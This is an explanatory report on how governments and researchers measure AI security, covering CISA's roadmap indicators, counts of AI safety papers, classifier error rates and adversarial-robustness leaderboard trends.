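# Measuring progress on AI security: publication counts, standards adoption and detection rates

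## What is AI security, and how have governments tried to measure it?

AI security is the branch of computer security concerned with artificial intelligence, meaning software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. Officials and researchers use the term in two senses. The first is protecting AI systems from attackers, who may, for instance, plant false examples in a system's training data or extract confidential details of the model. The second is protecting people and organizations from attacks made with AI, such as a break-in at a hospital by an intruder who used a chatbot to find the weak point in its network. Success in one does not bring success in the other, since a bank whose chatbot nobody can subvert may still lose money to a fraudster who uses a cloned voice.

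Official definitions are often wider. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian federal networks and coordinates protection of critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (CISA, 2023) includes the use of AI for cyber defence in AI security, along with the two senses above. By 2026 the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, was dividing the subject into securing AI models, using AI in cyber defence, and making sure that organisations understand the governance and data risks of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026). His list omits malicious use, although he has warned of it elsewhere.

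These shifts matter for measurement because the two original senses describe goals, while using AI in defence is a means. An agency can buy more AI tools every year and be no better protected, so a figure for "AI security" that includes these purchases will rise with spending whether or not attacks decrease.

### The vocabulary of measurement

An indicator is a figure collected regularly to show whether something is getting better or worse, such as the yearly number of house fires for fire safety. A proxy is an indicator that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. Lenders, for example, use credit scores because they cannot know in advance whether a borrower will repay. Nearly every indicator of AI security is a proxy, because attacks that never start leave no record and the most successful ones may go unnoticed for years.

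An output is what a programme produces, such as a guideline on testing chatbots. An outcome is what changes in the world, such as fewer successful attacks on chatbots. A related pair of terms applies to the figures. A measure of performance shows whether an agency did its work, for example whether it held the ten exercises it had planned, and a measure of effectiveness shows whether the work achieved its purpose, for example whether the participants contained the next real attack sooner. Usage varies a good deal. *Erfolgsmessung von KI-Strategien* (Heumann and Zahn, 2018), a German policy brief on judging the success of AI strategies, uses "output indicator" for any figure that relates to the achievement of goals, such as the number of AI patents. In the sense used here, a patent is a fairly remote output.

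Construct validity is how well a figure measures what people take it to measure. For example, a written test of traffic rules has some construct validity as a measure of safe driving, and an hour-long road test has more.

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tended to break down once monetary authorities used them for control. In its general form, the law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, an agency whose minister judges it by the number of guides it publishes has a reason to split one guide into five.

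Low construct validity and Goodhart's law describe different faults. An indicator with low construct validity is a poor measure from the start, whether or not anyone cares about it. Goodhart's law concerns an indicator that may have begun as a decent guide and became worse because people changed what they did. Suppose that an agency has 100 working days, that a thorough guide takes 50 days and that a short alert takes 5. An agency that wants its readers to be safer might write two guides, while one that wants a high publication count can write twenty alerts and make its indicator ten times as high. The count may have tracked the amount of useful advice reasonably well while nobody was watching it, but it stopped doing so because raising the count was easier than producing more useful advice.

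There is still a good case for proxies. At a 2019 Stanford workshop, summarised by Mishra, Clark and Perrault (2020) in *Measurement in AI Policy*, the economist Susan Athey pointed out that researchers studying how a school programme affects pupils' later earnings cannot wait ten years for the result, so they need a short-term measure that predicts it. She added that organisations often choose the wrong target, and that improving a short-term measure can work directly against the long-term outcome. Her argument implies that somebody has to check that the outcome tends to move with the proxy. Heumann and Zahn likewise want governments to set indicators and keep asking whether they measure what was wanted, because a high score should never be an end in itself.

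### CISA's roadmap

The CISA roadmap, which covered 2023 and 2024 and has since been archived by the agency, is the clearest example of a government agency attaching measures to AI security work. CISA (2023) announced it on 14 November as part of its response to an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed two weeks earlier. The roadmap divides CISA's work into five "lines of effort". For each line, it gives one or more "representative outcomes" and a "measurement approach", so readers can compare what CISA wanted with what it proposed to measure.

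| Line of effort | Main outcomes | Proposed measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own work | Defenders stop threats to critical networks before damaging intrusions | More responsible uses of AI tools in CISA's workflows | Whether the tools stopped any intrusion |
| 2. Assure AI systems | CISA spots risks early and adapts its guidance to AI; outsiders understand how to report flaws in AI | Increased adherence to CISA's guidance | Whether those who follow the guidance are harder to attack |
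| 3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | CISA protects AI systems from manipulation or abuse; operators manage AI risks better | Number of publications and engagements | Whether any system withstands manipulation |
| 4. Work with other agencies, foreign partners and the public | Everyone concerned shares clear guidance on AI security | Share of AI documents that CISA wrote with partners | Whether readers find the guidance clear, or follow it |
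| 5. Expand AI expertise in the workforce | CISA hires, trains and keeps staff with AI expertise | Increased AI expertise in the workforce | How anyone would tell |

The gap is widest in line 3. Its first outcome is that CISA "protects AI systems from adversarial manipulation or abuse", partly through tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined attack. Its measure is a count of documents and meetings. A document protects a system only if an operator reads it and makes the right change because of it, and the change then holds when an attacker tries. The count covers none of these steps. If CISA published twelve papers one year that nobody opened, and three the next year that every electricity company acted on, the indicator would show a decline. It would also count a long risk-management guide and an hour's meeting equally.

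Line 3 is also odd because its title concerns attacks made with AI, while its first outcome concerns attacks on AI systems. A single number therefore covers both senses of AI security, and a rise in it would not show which had received more attention.

CISA's second outcome in line 3 is the advancement of good practice "through the publication and dissemination of decision support materials". A count of publications is a reasonable measure of that outcome, because it would show whether the agency had done what it promised. The count becomes misleading only when someone treats it as evidence about the first outcome.

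Line 2 comes closer to measuring security, because adherence depends on people outside CISA and the agency cannot raise it merely by writing more. But CISA named no baseline, unit or method for finding out who adheres. The same is true of lines 1 and 5, where the proposed measure is simply that something good should increase. The measure in line 5, "increased AI expertise", repeats the outcome almost word for word. Its wording gives it very high construct validity, but nobody could collect data on it until someone had decided what counts as expertise.

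Line 4 does have a unit, but it shows how a proportion can mislead. Suppose CISA wrote ten AI documents in a year, six of them with partners, for a share of 60%. If it dropped two of the documents it would have written alone, the share would rise to six out of eight, or 75%, without any additional cooperation. Joint authorship also shows agreement among the authors, whereas the outcome concerns the people meant to use the guidance.

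Some of the roadmap's measures are easy to count but far from the goal, while others are close to the goal but impossible to count as they stand. CISA's staff called the measures "notional", promised more specific ones in the agency's annual operating plans, and conceded that "identifying appropriate measures of effectiveness and vice measurements of performance is challenging" ("vice" here seems to mean "in place of"). A new programme also has reason to start with outputs, because it has little else to show in its first year, and if successful attacks on AI systems in power stations are rare, a drop from two to one would mean very little.

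CISA did better in its ordinary cybersecurity work. In its cybersecurity strategic plan for fiscal years 2024 to 2026, CISA (2025) separated "enabling measures" from "measures of effectiveness". For the goal of addressing immediate threats, the enabling measure is how much of the threat activity on government and infrastructure networks the agency can see. The measures of effectiveness for the first objective under that goal are shorter times to detect intruders, shorter times to repair the damage from each intrusion, and a smaller impact from incidents. The agency also promised to "fail fast" by changing course on any programme that did not have the expected effect. The measures of effectiveness are imperfect, since CISA can time only the intrusions that somebody eventually finds, but each concerns what happens to an attacker or a victim. CISA probably did better here because it already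 had sensors on federal networks, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit, and years of incidents to learn from. In 2023 it had no comparable stream of data on attacks on AI systems.

### What became of the measures

CISA does not appear to have published results for any of the roadmap's five measures. What it has published mostly describes outputs. In a Q&A about the roadmap, CISA announced tabletop exercises on AI incidents for 2024 and an incident response playbook by the end of that year. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* web page lists the exercise of 13 June 2024, the federal government's first with the private sector on AI security incidents, and a pilot project in which the agency used AI to find and repair flaws in government software. In its review of the 2024 fiscal year, CISA claimed "meaningful progress toward safer and more secure technology products" through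 its programme to make manufacturers responsible for the security of what they sell. Its evidence included an update to its own guidance. The new guidance may well have been better, but the update does not show that the products were safer.

To show that a risk has fallen, an agency also needs to know how large it was to begin with. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, examined federal agencies' assessments of AI risk in the critical infrastructure sectors they oversee. In December 2024 it reported that no agency had fully matched its protective measures to the risks, because none had evaluated the level of risk. The agencies pointed out that they had been given only 90 days, and GAO attributed much of the problem to incomplete instructions from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

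### Measures in current national plans

Recent American plans list many actions on AI security but few ways to tell whether they worked. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, covers both senses of the term. CyberScoop noted that it urges the owners of critical infrastructure to defend themselves with AI tools and also treats AI systems as vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* highlights plans for a centre where companies and agencies would share information about AI threats, a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies, and revised CISA playbooks that take account of AI. Anyone can check whether a centre has opened or a standard has appeared, but these are outputs, and the government could complete all of them without preventing any attacks.

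The national cyber strategy of March 2026 is broader still. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) counts six pillars in it and finds that each mirrors earlier government policy. Under one pillar, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the administration commits to securing the whole AI "technology stack", from data centres to models. This is an ambitious outcome, but EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) noted that the administration had not yet explained in detail how CISA would carry out its share with its limited capacity.

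An executive order on AI followed in June 2026. It gave CISA 30 days to issue guidance or binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian federal agencies. It also told CISA to help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain AI tools to defend themselves. Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) reported that at least one directive would require agencies to secure large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Whether CISA meets the deadline is a simple yes-or-no measure of its performance.

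CISA published its new strategy, *CISA 2030*, on 26 October 2026, without the measures it will use to judge success. According to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026), the agency intends to lead the securing of new technologies, including "superintelligence", and will submit a plan with "measures of success" within 180 days, by late April 2027. A first progress report is due within a year. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) describes the same commitment as one to measure outcomes, while MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* uses the more neutral phrase "measurement approach". The same distinction caused problems for the roadmap, and it will stay unresolved until the plan appears.

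In May 2026 the US budget office changed its rules on the security records that agencies must keep. Mike Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, explained the change by writing that cybersecurity success "is not measured by how much data we collect" but by how effectively agencies can detect, understand and respond to an adversary, as Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts* (2026) reported. In November Greg Bird, a CISA official, made a similar point about "zero trust", a way of building networks so that no user or device has access by default. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) quotes him as saying that 90% of the large federal agencies had begun to adopt it. He wanted them to also show that the tools detect threats and limit an attacker's movements.

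A day earlier, auditors had found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully addressed selected official guidance on planning for zero trust, leaving 5 (23%) that had. Both figures can be true, because beginning is much easier than planning fully, and neither measures attacks. Both are about general cybersecurity, but a percentage for the adoption of AI guidance would be ambiguous in the same way.

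Vague wording can do as much harm as a measure only distantly related to its target. When CISA proposed in 2026 to raise the quality of the international catalogue of known software flaws, partly because AI was adding to the number of reports, it spoke of "effective governance" and "high-quality records". In ITPro's *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program*, Ronald Lewis of the software security company Black Duck objected that such terms are subjective. He asked what error rate would be acceptable and how quickly a new report should be processed, questions that would have improved the roadmap too.

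Outside the United States, the best comparison covers national AI strategies in general rather than AI security specifically. In *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues (2025) looked for indicators in the strategies of twelve countries, most of which date from 2017 to 2021. Germany, Argentina, Canada, South Korea and Mexico used indicators systematically. France, India and the United Kingdom had none but planned or seemed likely to add them, and the British strategy explicitly left the task for later. Australia, China, Chile and the United States neither used indicators nor planned to. Argentina's plan contained more than 70 indicators but did not say where the data would come from.

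The researchers started from 56 indicators that a Brazilian institute had drawn up in seven groups, including AI adoption, knowledge production, training and jobs. No group was devoted to protecting AI systems or protecting people from AI, and the closest entry concerned the use of AI in public security. Indicators of knowledge production, such as publications and scientific collaboration, were relatively common in the strategies. But few strategies included a count of publications by AI topic, which a government would need to follow research on AI security.

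Such counts of academic papers differ from the count in line 3 of the roadmap, though both are called "publications". Line 3 counts CISA's own publications, which its staff can decide to increase, and the total gives some indication of the agency's effort. Academic papers come from thousands of researchers whom no agency directs, and their number depends on funding, fashion, the general growth of AI research and how the person counting defines the field. A ministry would find the academic count harder to inflate, but a rise would also be harder to explain.

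A government that wants to measure AI security can therefore easily get three indicators, but each is a sound proxy only under certain conditions. More research papers indicate better security if the research produces defences that work and developers build them into real systems. Wider adoption of guidelines and standards indicates better security if organisations do what they report and doing it stops attacks. A higher detection rate, the share of attacks that a detector flags, indicates better security if the test attacks resemble those that real adversaries use and somebody acts on the alarms.

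## Why do different counts of AI security papers disagree?

Counts of research papers on similar subjects over the same years differ widely. The Research Almanac, a public dashboard run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists 11,829 articles on AI safety with at least one American author from 2019 to 2024, and growth of 66% over the period. For China, it lists 6,772 articles and growth of 365%. A 2026 count of papers accepted at three machine-learning conferences includes 9 on AI safety in 2019 and 370 in 2024, about 41 times as many.

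Both counts concern AI safety, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend without harmful side effects. The field overlaps with AI security because an attacker can cause harmful behaviour, but it also covers faults that can occur without an attacker, such as a recruitment program that discriminates against women. A government looking for a figure on AI security will mostly find figures on AI safety, and has to work out how much of each figure concerns security.

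### How to count papers

Suppose researchers in Leeds and Toronto write a paper about planting false examples in the training data of a speech-recognition system, an attack called data poisoning. They post it online as a preprint, a version that has not yet passed peer review, and later present it at a security conference. Five choices by the people counting determine whether the paper is included and how much it adds to the total.

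1. Choose a corpus, the collection of publications to search. ETO's *Documentation* for its Merged Academic Corpus describes more than 280 million articles, preprints included, which ETO draws from five databases and checks for duplicates. The conference count covers the 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. The poisoning paper belongs to ETO's corpus but not to the conference count, because its authors took it elsewhere.

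2. Define the field. ETO counts research that mainly aims to make AI systems perform their intended functions with few harmful side effects in real use. It made the definition broad on purpose, so work on bias and on explaining a system's decisions qualifies. The conference count has a narrower idea of safety, centred on the most advanced AI systems and on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

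3. Classify the papers. Software does most of this, because the collections are too large to read. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses keywords to find papers on responsible AI. ETO trained a classifier on examples that its staff had labelled. The researchers behind the conference count gave every title and abstract to a large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with written criteria. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes a further approach, grouping papers that cite one another, which can find relevant work that does not use the expected words but produces groups that fit no neat topic.

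4. Assign the papers to countries. ETO credits an article once to every country where an author's organisation is based. The poisoning paper would add one to the British total and one to the Canadian total, and a second author in Leeds would change neither.

5. Choose a denominator, if the result is to be a share. The American share of AI safety articles in the Almanac is 21%. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac explains that articles without information on the authors' affiliations still count towards the worldwide total, although they may not count for any country. Every national share is therefore somewhat too low.

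Countries' shares of publications can depend heavily on whether the total includes publications with no known country. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024 to China and 7.3% to the United States, but 39.3% had no known country. Excluding those would raise the shares to about 29% and 12%.

### Why one count grew by 66% and another 41-fold

Part of the gap comes from comparing one country with the whole world, but the Almanac's figures for other large producers are also far below a 41-fold increase. ETO's count is also much larger. If 11,829 articles are 21% of its total, ETO found roughly 56,000 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, compared with 585 in the conference count. The conference count started at only nine papers in 2019, so one more that year would have reduced the multiple from 41 to 37.

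The conferences also grew, from 2,701 accepted papers in 2019 to 8,905 in 2024, or about 3.3-fold. Over the same period, the share of papers on safety rose about 12.5-fold, from 0.3% to 4.2%. Multiplying the two gives the 41-fold rise in the number of safety papers. The rise in the share is therefore the better measure of how much attention researchers were paying to safety.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how each count defines safety. The conference count sorts papers on truthfulness, reliability and explainability into one class outside safety, and papers on ethics and fairness into another. ETO would count many of these as safety papers, so its 2019 total is much larger and the same number of new papers produces a smaller percentage increase.

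Stanford HAI's figures show this effect at some of the same conferences. Its keyword search covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, plus AAAI, AIES and FAccT. Under "security and safety" it found 162 papers in 2019, 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025. The 2019 figure is 18 times the conference count's, and the three additional conferences can hardly account for that. By 2025 the conference count was higher, with 744 safety papers at only three conferences compared with Stanford HAI's 641 at six.

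The most likely explanation is that the conference count applies a definition from 2026 to papers from 2019. In 2019 much of the work on attacking AI concerned adversarial examples, such as images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. Few of those papers discussed misaligned AI, and a language model classifying papers as "frontier" safety research could reasonably have put many of them under reliability. Research on attacks was already substantial by then. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) sorted by hand the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and found that attack papers pulled ahead of defence papers in number from about 2016. So the 41-fold increase measures the arrival of a particular idea of AI safety at the main conferences, and is a poor guide to the growth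 of research on attacks.

The two sources give conflicting impressions of the same events. Stanford HAI reports that responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and explainability as well as security and safety, has stayed at around 8% of accepted papers at the general conferences since 2019. In the conference count, safety rose from 0.3% of accepted papers to 6.1% in 2025. Both could be true if researchers moved to safety from other responsible AI topics, or began to describe similar work in different words.

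### How often the classifier is wrong

ETO is unusually open about its errors. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each article as relevant or irrelevant to AI safety. Other researchers at CSET independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label in 75% of cases. Of the articles the trained classifier selected, 73.1% were relevant (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all relevant articles (its recall).

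Of every 1,000 articles the classifier selects, about 731 are relevant and 269 are not. If those 731 are 79.8% of all relevant articles, there are about 916 in total, and the classifier missed 185. The count of 1,000 is only 9% too high because the wrongly included articles roughly offset the missing ones. The list itself is less accurate, since more than one in four articles on it are off the subject. The real precision may also be lower than 73.1%, because ETO drew some of its labelled articles from conferences and workshops close to AI safety, and a larger share of a classifier's selections are usually wrong when relevant articles are rarer.

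Classification errors distort the measured growth rate mainly when they change over time, and ETO's method could have produced such errors. ETO produced training labels in bulk with 83 rules it wrote, some of which used publication dates. If a rule made recent articles more likely to receive the AI safety label, the classifier could have learned the same bias and overstated growth. ETO's documentation does not give error rates by year, so outsiders cannot tell whether this effect exists or how large it is.

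The conference count, by contrast, has no reported precision or recall, but its criteria, its code and the language model's reasoning for each paper are public, so anyone can check individual decisions. Its makers also acknowledged that the border between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy.

### Is there a count of AI security alone?

ETO's definition of safety covers research on adversarial inputs, so a paper on fooling an image classifier usually counts. The definition does not name data poisoning, but it does mention corrupted input data, so the paper from Leeds and Toronto would probably count too. The definition leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, which may exclude work on stopping attackers from extracting personal details from a model. It also leaves out research on using AI to address safety problems in other domains, such as detecting intruders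 in a network.

In the conference count, each safety paper falls under one of 17 topics. Adversarial robustness has 298 papers, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) has 286, and safeguards have 199. Together these are 783 of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, or about a third. Data poisoning again has no category of its own. Stanford HAI defines security and safety separately but reports them as a single number.

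The closest thing to a regular count of AI security papers is a newer page in the Almanac. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced a page on adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against them, and another on AI in cyber defence. The first covers a large part of protecting AI systems from attack, while the second is mostly about AI as a tool for defenders. Neither is devoted to attacks made with AI, and no regular count appears to cover such attacks together with the protection of AI systems.

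ETO ranks the United States first in AI safety research but China first in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacking and defending AI. China has 8,984 articles in that field, with growth of 105%, while the United States has 6,064, with a decline of 9%.

The counts on the two pages are also hard to reconcile. China has 2,212 more articles on adversarial machine learning than on AI safety, so ETO's safety count must leave out at least that many adversarial machine learning articles, even though its definition of safety includes adversarial inputs. For India the minimum is 1,521. One cause may be that ETO uses different methods for different topics. For academic subjects, it generally compares an article's text with Wikipedia's description of the subject and accepts the article if the subject is among its three best matches, a standard ETO calls liberal. This method might also let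 in papers on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images that need not involve an attacker, despite the name.

The choice of corpus affects paper counts in security more than in most subjects, because security researchers have their own conferences. Of the 1,162 attack and defence papers that Zhang collected, 629 (54%) appeared at AI venues and 279 (24%) at security venues such as USENIX Security. The rest were preprints or appeared elsewhere. A count limited to AI conferences would have missed the 279 papers at security venues. The 24% is only a rough guide, because Zhang took the papers from the reference lists of reviews. Most of those reviews were published at security venues, and their authors may cite their own community more often.

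### How the ranking of countries changes

The Almanac has several measures for comparing countries. The table shows ETO's published figures for AI safety and adds one calculated column, the percentage of each country's articles that are highly cited. ETO counts an article as highly cited if it is among the 10% most cited of its year, so a country with an average record would have about 10%.

| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited as share of country's own |
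|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% |

India ranks first by growth, fifth by number of articles and eighth by number of highly cited articles, tied with Italy at 100 each. Singapore ranks seventh by number of highly cited articles but is not among the ten countries with the most articles. Australia has more citations per article than the United States.

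India's growth rate needs the most care because India published so few articles in 2019. If each country's output had grown by a constant annual percentage, India would have gone from about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,020 in 2024, and the United States from about 1,510 to about 2,500. Annual output would have risen by 950 to 1,000 articles in both countries, but India's percentage growth over the period would be more than twenty times that of the United States. These figures are approximate, since actual growth was surely less regular.

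The citation average puts India at a disadvantage, because a country whose output has grown fast will have mostly recent articles, and an article from late 2024 has had much less time to collect citations than one from 2020. The highly cited figure avoids much of this problem by comparing articles with others from the same year. India still does badly on it, at 4.3%, so the age of its articles only partly explains its low average. China's citation average is about a quarter below the American one, but almost the same proportion of its articles are highly cited. A few extremely famous papers will give a country a high average, but each adds no more to the count of highly cited papers than any other paper in it.

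Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, and it is unclear how closely that relates to security. A paper that describes a flawed defence may get hundreds of citations from people showing how to break it.

### Errors that come from the data

A ranking can also change because the database behind it changed. In an earlier release, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gave about 45,000 AI safety articles for 2018 to 2023, 30% of them with American authors. That is about 13,500 articles, more than the 11,829 in the current release, which covers 2019 to 2024. For that drop to be real, American authors would have to have published about 1,700 more articles in 2018 than in 2024, but ETO's figures show American output growing. The decline in the American share from 30% to 21% must therefore come largely from changes in the data. In October 2025 ETO updated its sources and the model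 that matches authors' affiliations with organisations, and it has described the new affiliation data as more accurate.

Stanford HAI's count by country calls for similar caution. American authors had 788 of the responsible AI papers at the six conferences in 2024, and Chinese authors had 322. In 2025 the American count fell by exactly half, to 394, and the Chinese count rose to 812, while the number of papers from all countries rose by 19%. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally. That may be right, but research communities rarely halve their output in a year, so it is worth checking how the papers were matched to countries before looking for a cause in policy.

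The Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, which mostly affects its counts for China. ETO says that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language data hard to obtain. China's lead in adversarial machine learning is therefore probably larger than the Almanac shows, and America's lead in AI safety may be smaller.

Delay also affects the counts. ETO warns that figures for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. The Almanac's 2024 data became public in 2026, and a programme that began funding research in 2025 might not have a reasonably full count of its papers until 2028 or later. Delay can also produce a false decline. In Zhang's collection, the numbers of attack and defence papers both fall after 2022, which Zhang attributes mainly to the time it takes to write and publish reviews.

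Every count omits companies' unpublished work, and ETO has no way of knowing how much there is. Zhang suggests that this omission may distort the balance of the literature, since an outsider who discovers a flaw has good reason to publish it, while a company has little reason to describe its defences. Some indirect evidence suggests that companies now publish less of their important work. According to Stanford HAI, industry alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, although it produced over 90% of the notable AI models released in 2025. The counts may therefore miss some of the best defences of widely used systems.

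### How people can inflate a paper count

Researchers have a reason to inflate the count when a ministry pays them per paper or a university requires a certain number of papers for promotion. The simplest way is to split one study into several. A team that tests four attacks on a chatbot could publish one thorough paper or four thin ones. ETO's duplicate check matches records on details such as title, abstract and references, so it would correctly treat the four as different articles, and the count would rise from one to four with no new findings. Counting citations would only partly correct for this, because each of the four papers can cite the other three.

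Some businesses, known as paper mills, sell authorship of formulaic or invented papers, and language models have made plausible text easy to produce. ETO's classifier and the conference count both rely on titles and abstracts, so an empty paper with the right vocabulary counts as much as a careful one unless reviewers reject it. The conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, while ETO's corpus includes preprints, so its papers face much less screening.

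International collaboration is a more legitimate way to raise a country's count. Suppose two countries each produce 50 articles, and every article gains a co-author from the other country who might only have commented on the draft. ETO's rule would credit each country with 100 articles. Splitting the credit for each article among its countries would bring each total back to 50, but would also give less credit to genuine cooperation.

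Relabelling existing work as safety research takes little effort. When funders favour safety, a researcher who works on the reliability of medical software can add a sentence about safe AI to the abstract. This can happen across a whole field without anyone being dishonest, and it may explain some of the rise in the safety share since 2019. A classifier cannot easily tell a change of subject from a change of wording, but a reader can by examining a random sample of papers from each year.

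### What paper counts can show

These faults matter less for finding where research is scarce. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, 9 concern control (keeping an AI system in check even if it is trying to cause harm) and 657 concern interpretability (trying to understand what happens inside a model). No plausible classification error would close a gap that large. A funder can use the count to decide where to look next, but it does not establish that almost nobody studies control, because much of that work appears in preprints, reports and workshops.

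Zhang's collection gives a similar lead within security. A review of black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a model but cannot see inside it, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Some of this imbalance arises because the review is about how to evaluate attacks, so a funder would want to search for defences separately before concluding that nobody had worked on them. The counts also don't show whether more papers on defence would make real systems harder to attack.

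A ministry can also use a count to find grant reviewers, foreign partners or universities with relevant expertise. ETO advises against using the Almanac alone to decide which countries are ahead or behind. The safest way to use a trend is to follow a topic's share of all AI papers within one release of one database, and to recalculate earlier years whenever the corpus, definition or classifier changes.

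## Does more research make AI systems harder to attack?

Adversarial examples are slightly altered inputs that cause a model to make errors. Research on them offers the best chance to check whether security improves as papers accumulate, because there are thousands of papers, a running list of them, and one public leaderboard on which researchers have scored defences since 2020. Few other parts of AI security have a standard measure of whether defences work.

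### Robust accuracy

The RobustBench leaderboard ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attacker has altered them. Its table with the most entries uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as frogs and ships. Each pixel has red, green and blue values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. A person can normally still recognize the object in the altered image.

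Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly, so its "clean" accuracy is 90%. An attack program then searches, within the limit of 8, for a change to each image that makes the model mislabel it. If it succeeds with 200 of the 900, robust accuracy is 70%, because the 100 images the model originally mislabeled also count as failures. If a second program then finds changes that work for another 100 images, robust accuracy drops to 60%, even though the model is the same.

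A published robust accuracy figure is an upper limit that can only fall as testers find better attacks. RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attack methods and counts an image as safe only if all four fail.

### The list and the leaderboard

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher now at the AI company Anthropic, compiled the running list. In a reading guide last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) put it at more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*, which announced that a research group there would continue it. By 1 September 2026, Waseda University had added 2,806 papers, bringing the total to about 16,500.

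The continuation of Carlini's list is rougher than the original. A classifier trained on his entries selects the papers, and the Waseda group shows any paper that scores 40% or more. The August 2026 selection includes a study of how well software recognises AI-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, which has little to do with adversarial examples. But the growth from about 1,000 papers is too large for any plausible number of selection errors to obscure.

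The table shows the best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at the end of each year, based on when the models were published. RobustBench scored the models from before 2020 retroactively.

| Year | Best robust accuracy so far | Clean accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
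| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The record was unchanged in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 defended models in this table of the leaderboard. None of them is from after 2024. Progress may have stopped, or researchers may have turned to language models and stopped submitting entries.

Defences improved, but not in step with the number of papers. The best model misread 56 of every 100 altered images in 2018 and 25 in 2024. Robust accuracy, the share of altered images a model reads correctly, rose by 15.5 points between 2018 and 2019, when the field had produced roughly 1,000 papers. The next 15.8 points took five years, and the list of papers had grown by about 12,000 by the time it stopped being updated. Dividing papers by points would make little sense, because most of those papers were not trying to raise this score. They describe new attacks,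 or concern speech, malware or medical scans.

Some of the rise also came from scale. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, but the 2023 record-holder trained on an additional 50 million artificial ones. Another method from that year scored 67.3% with 20 million artificial images, and 70.7% with 50 million and a much larger network. In 2023, a government might have raised the score more by funding computing time than by funding more papers.

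### What robustness costs

A company choosing a model also has to consider its accuracy on ordinary images. Most of the leading models use adversarial training, in which developers add altered images with the right labels to the training data, and such models tend to misread ordinary images more often. Bunzel compared the defended models with ordinary ones, which papers on robustness rarely do. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, or 64 mistakes per 1,000 unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%, or 5 mistakes per 1,000.

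Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. An ordinary model gets almost every attacked image wrong (the one on the leaderboard scores 0.0%), while the defended model gets 75.3% of them right. If all mistakes are equally serious, the defended model is better only when more than about 7% of all images come from attackers. A bank checking identity documents might accept the loss of accuracy even if attacks were far rarer, because one successful forgery could cost it more than asking dozens of honest customers for a second photograph. The ordinary model is clearly better for a shop that sorts holiday pictures.

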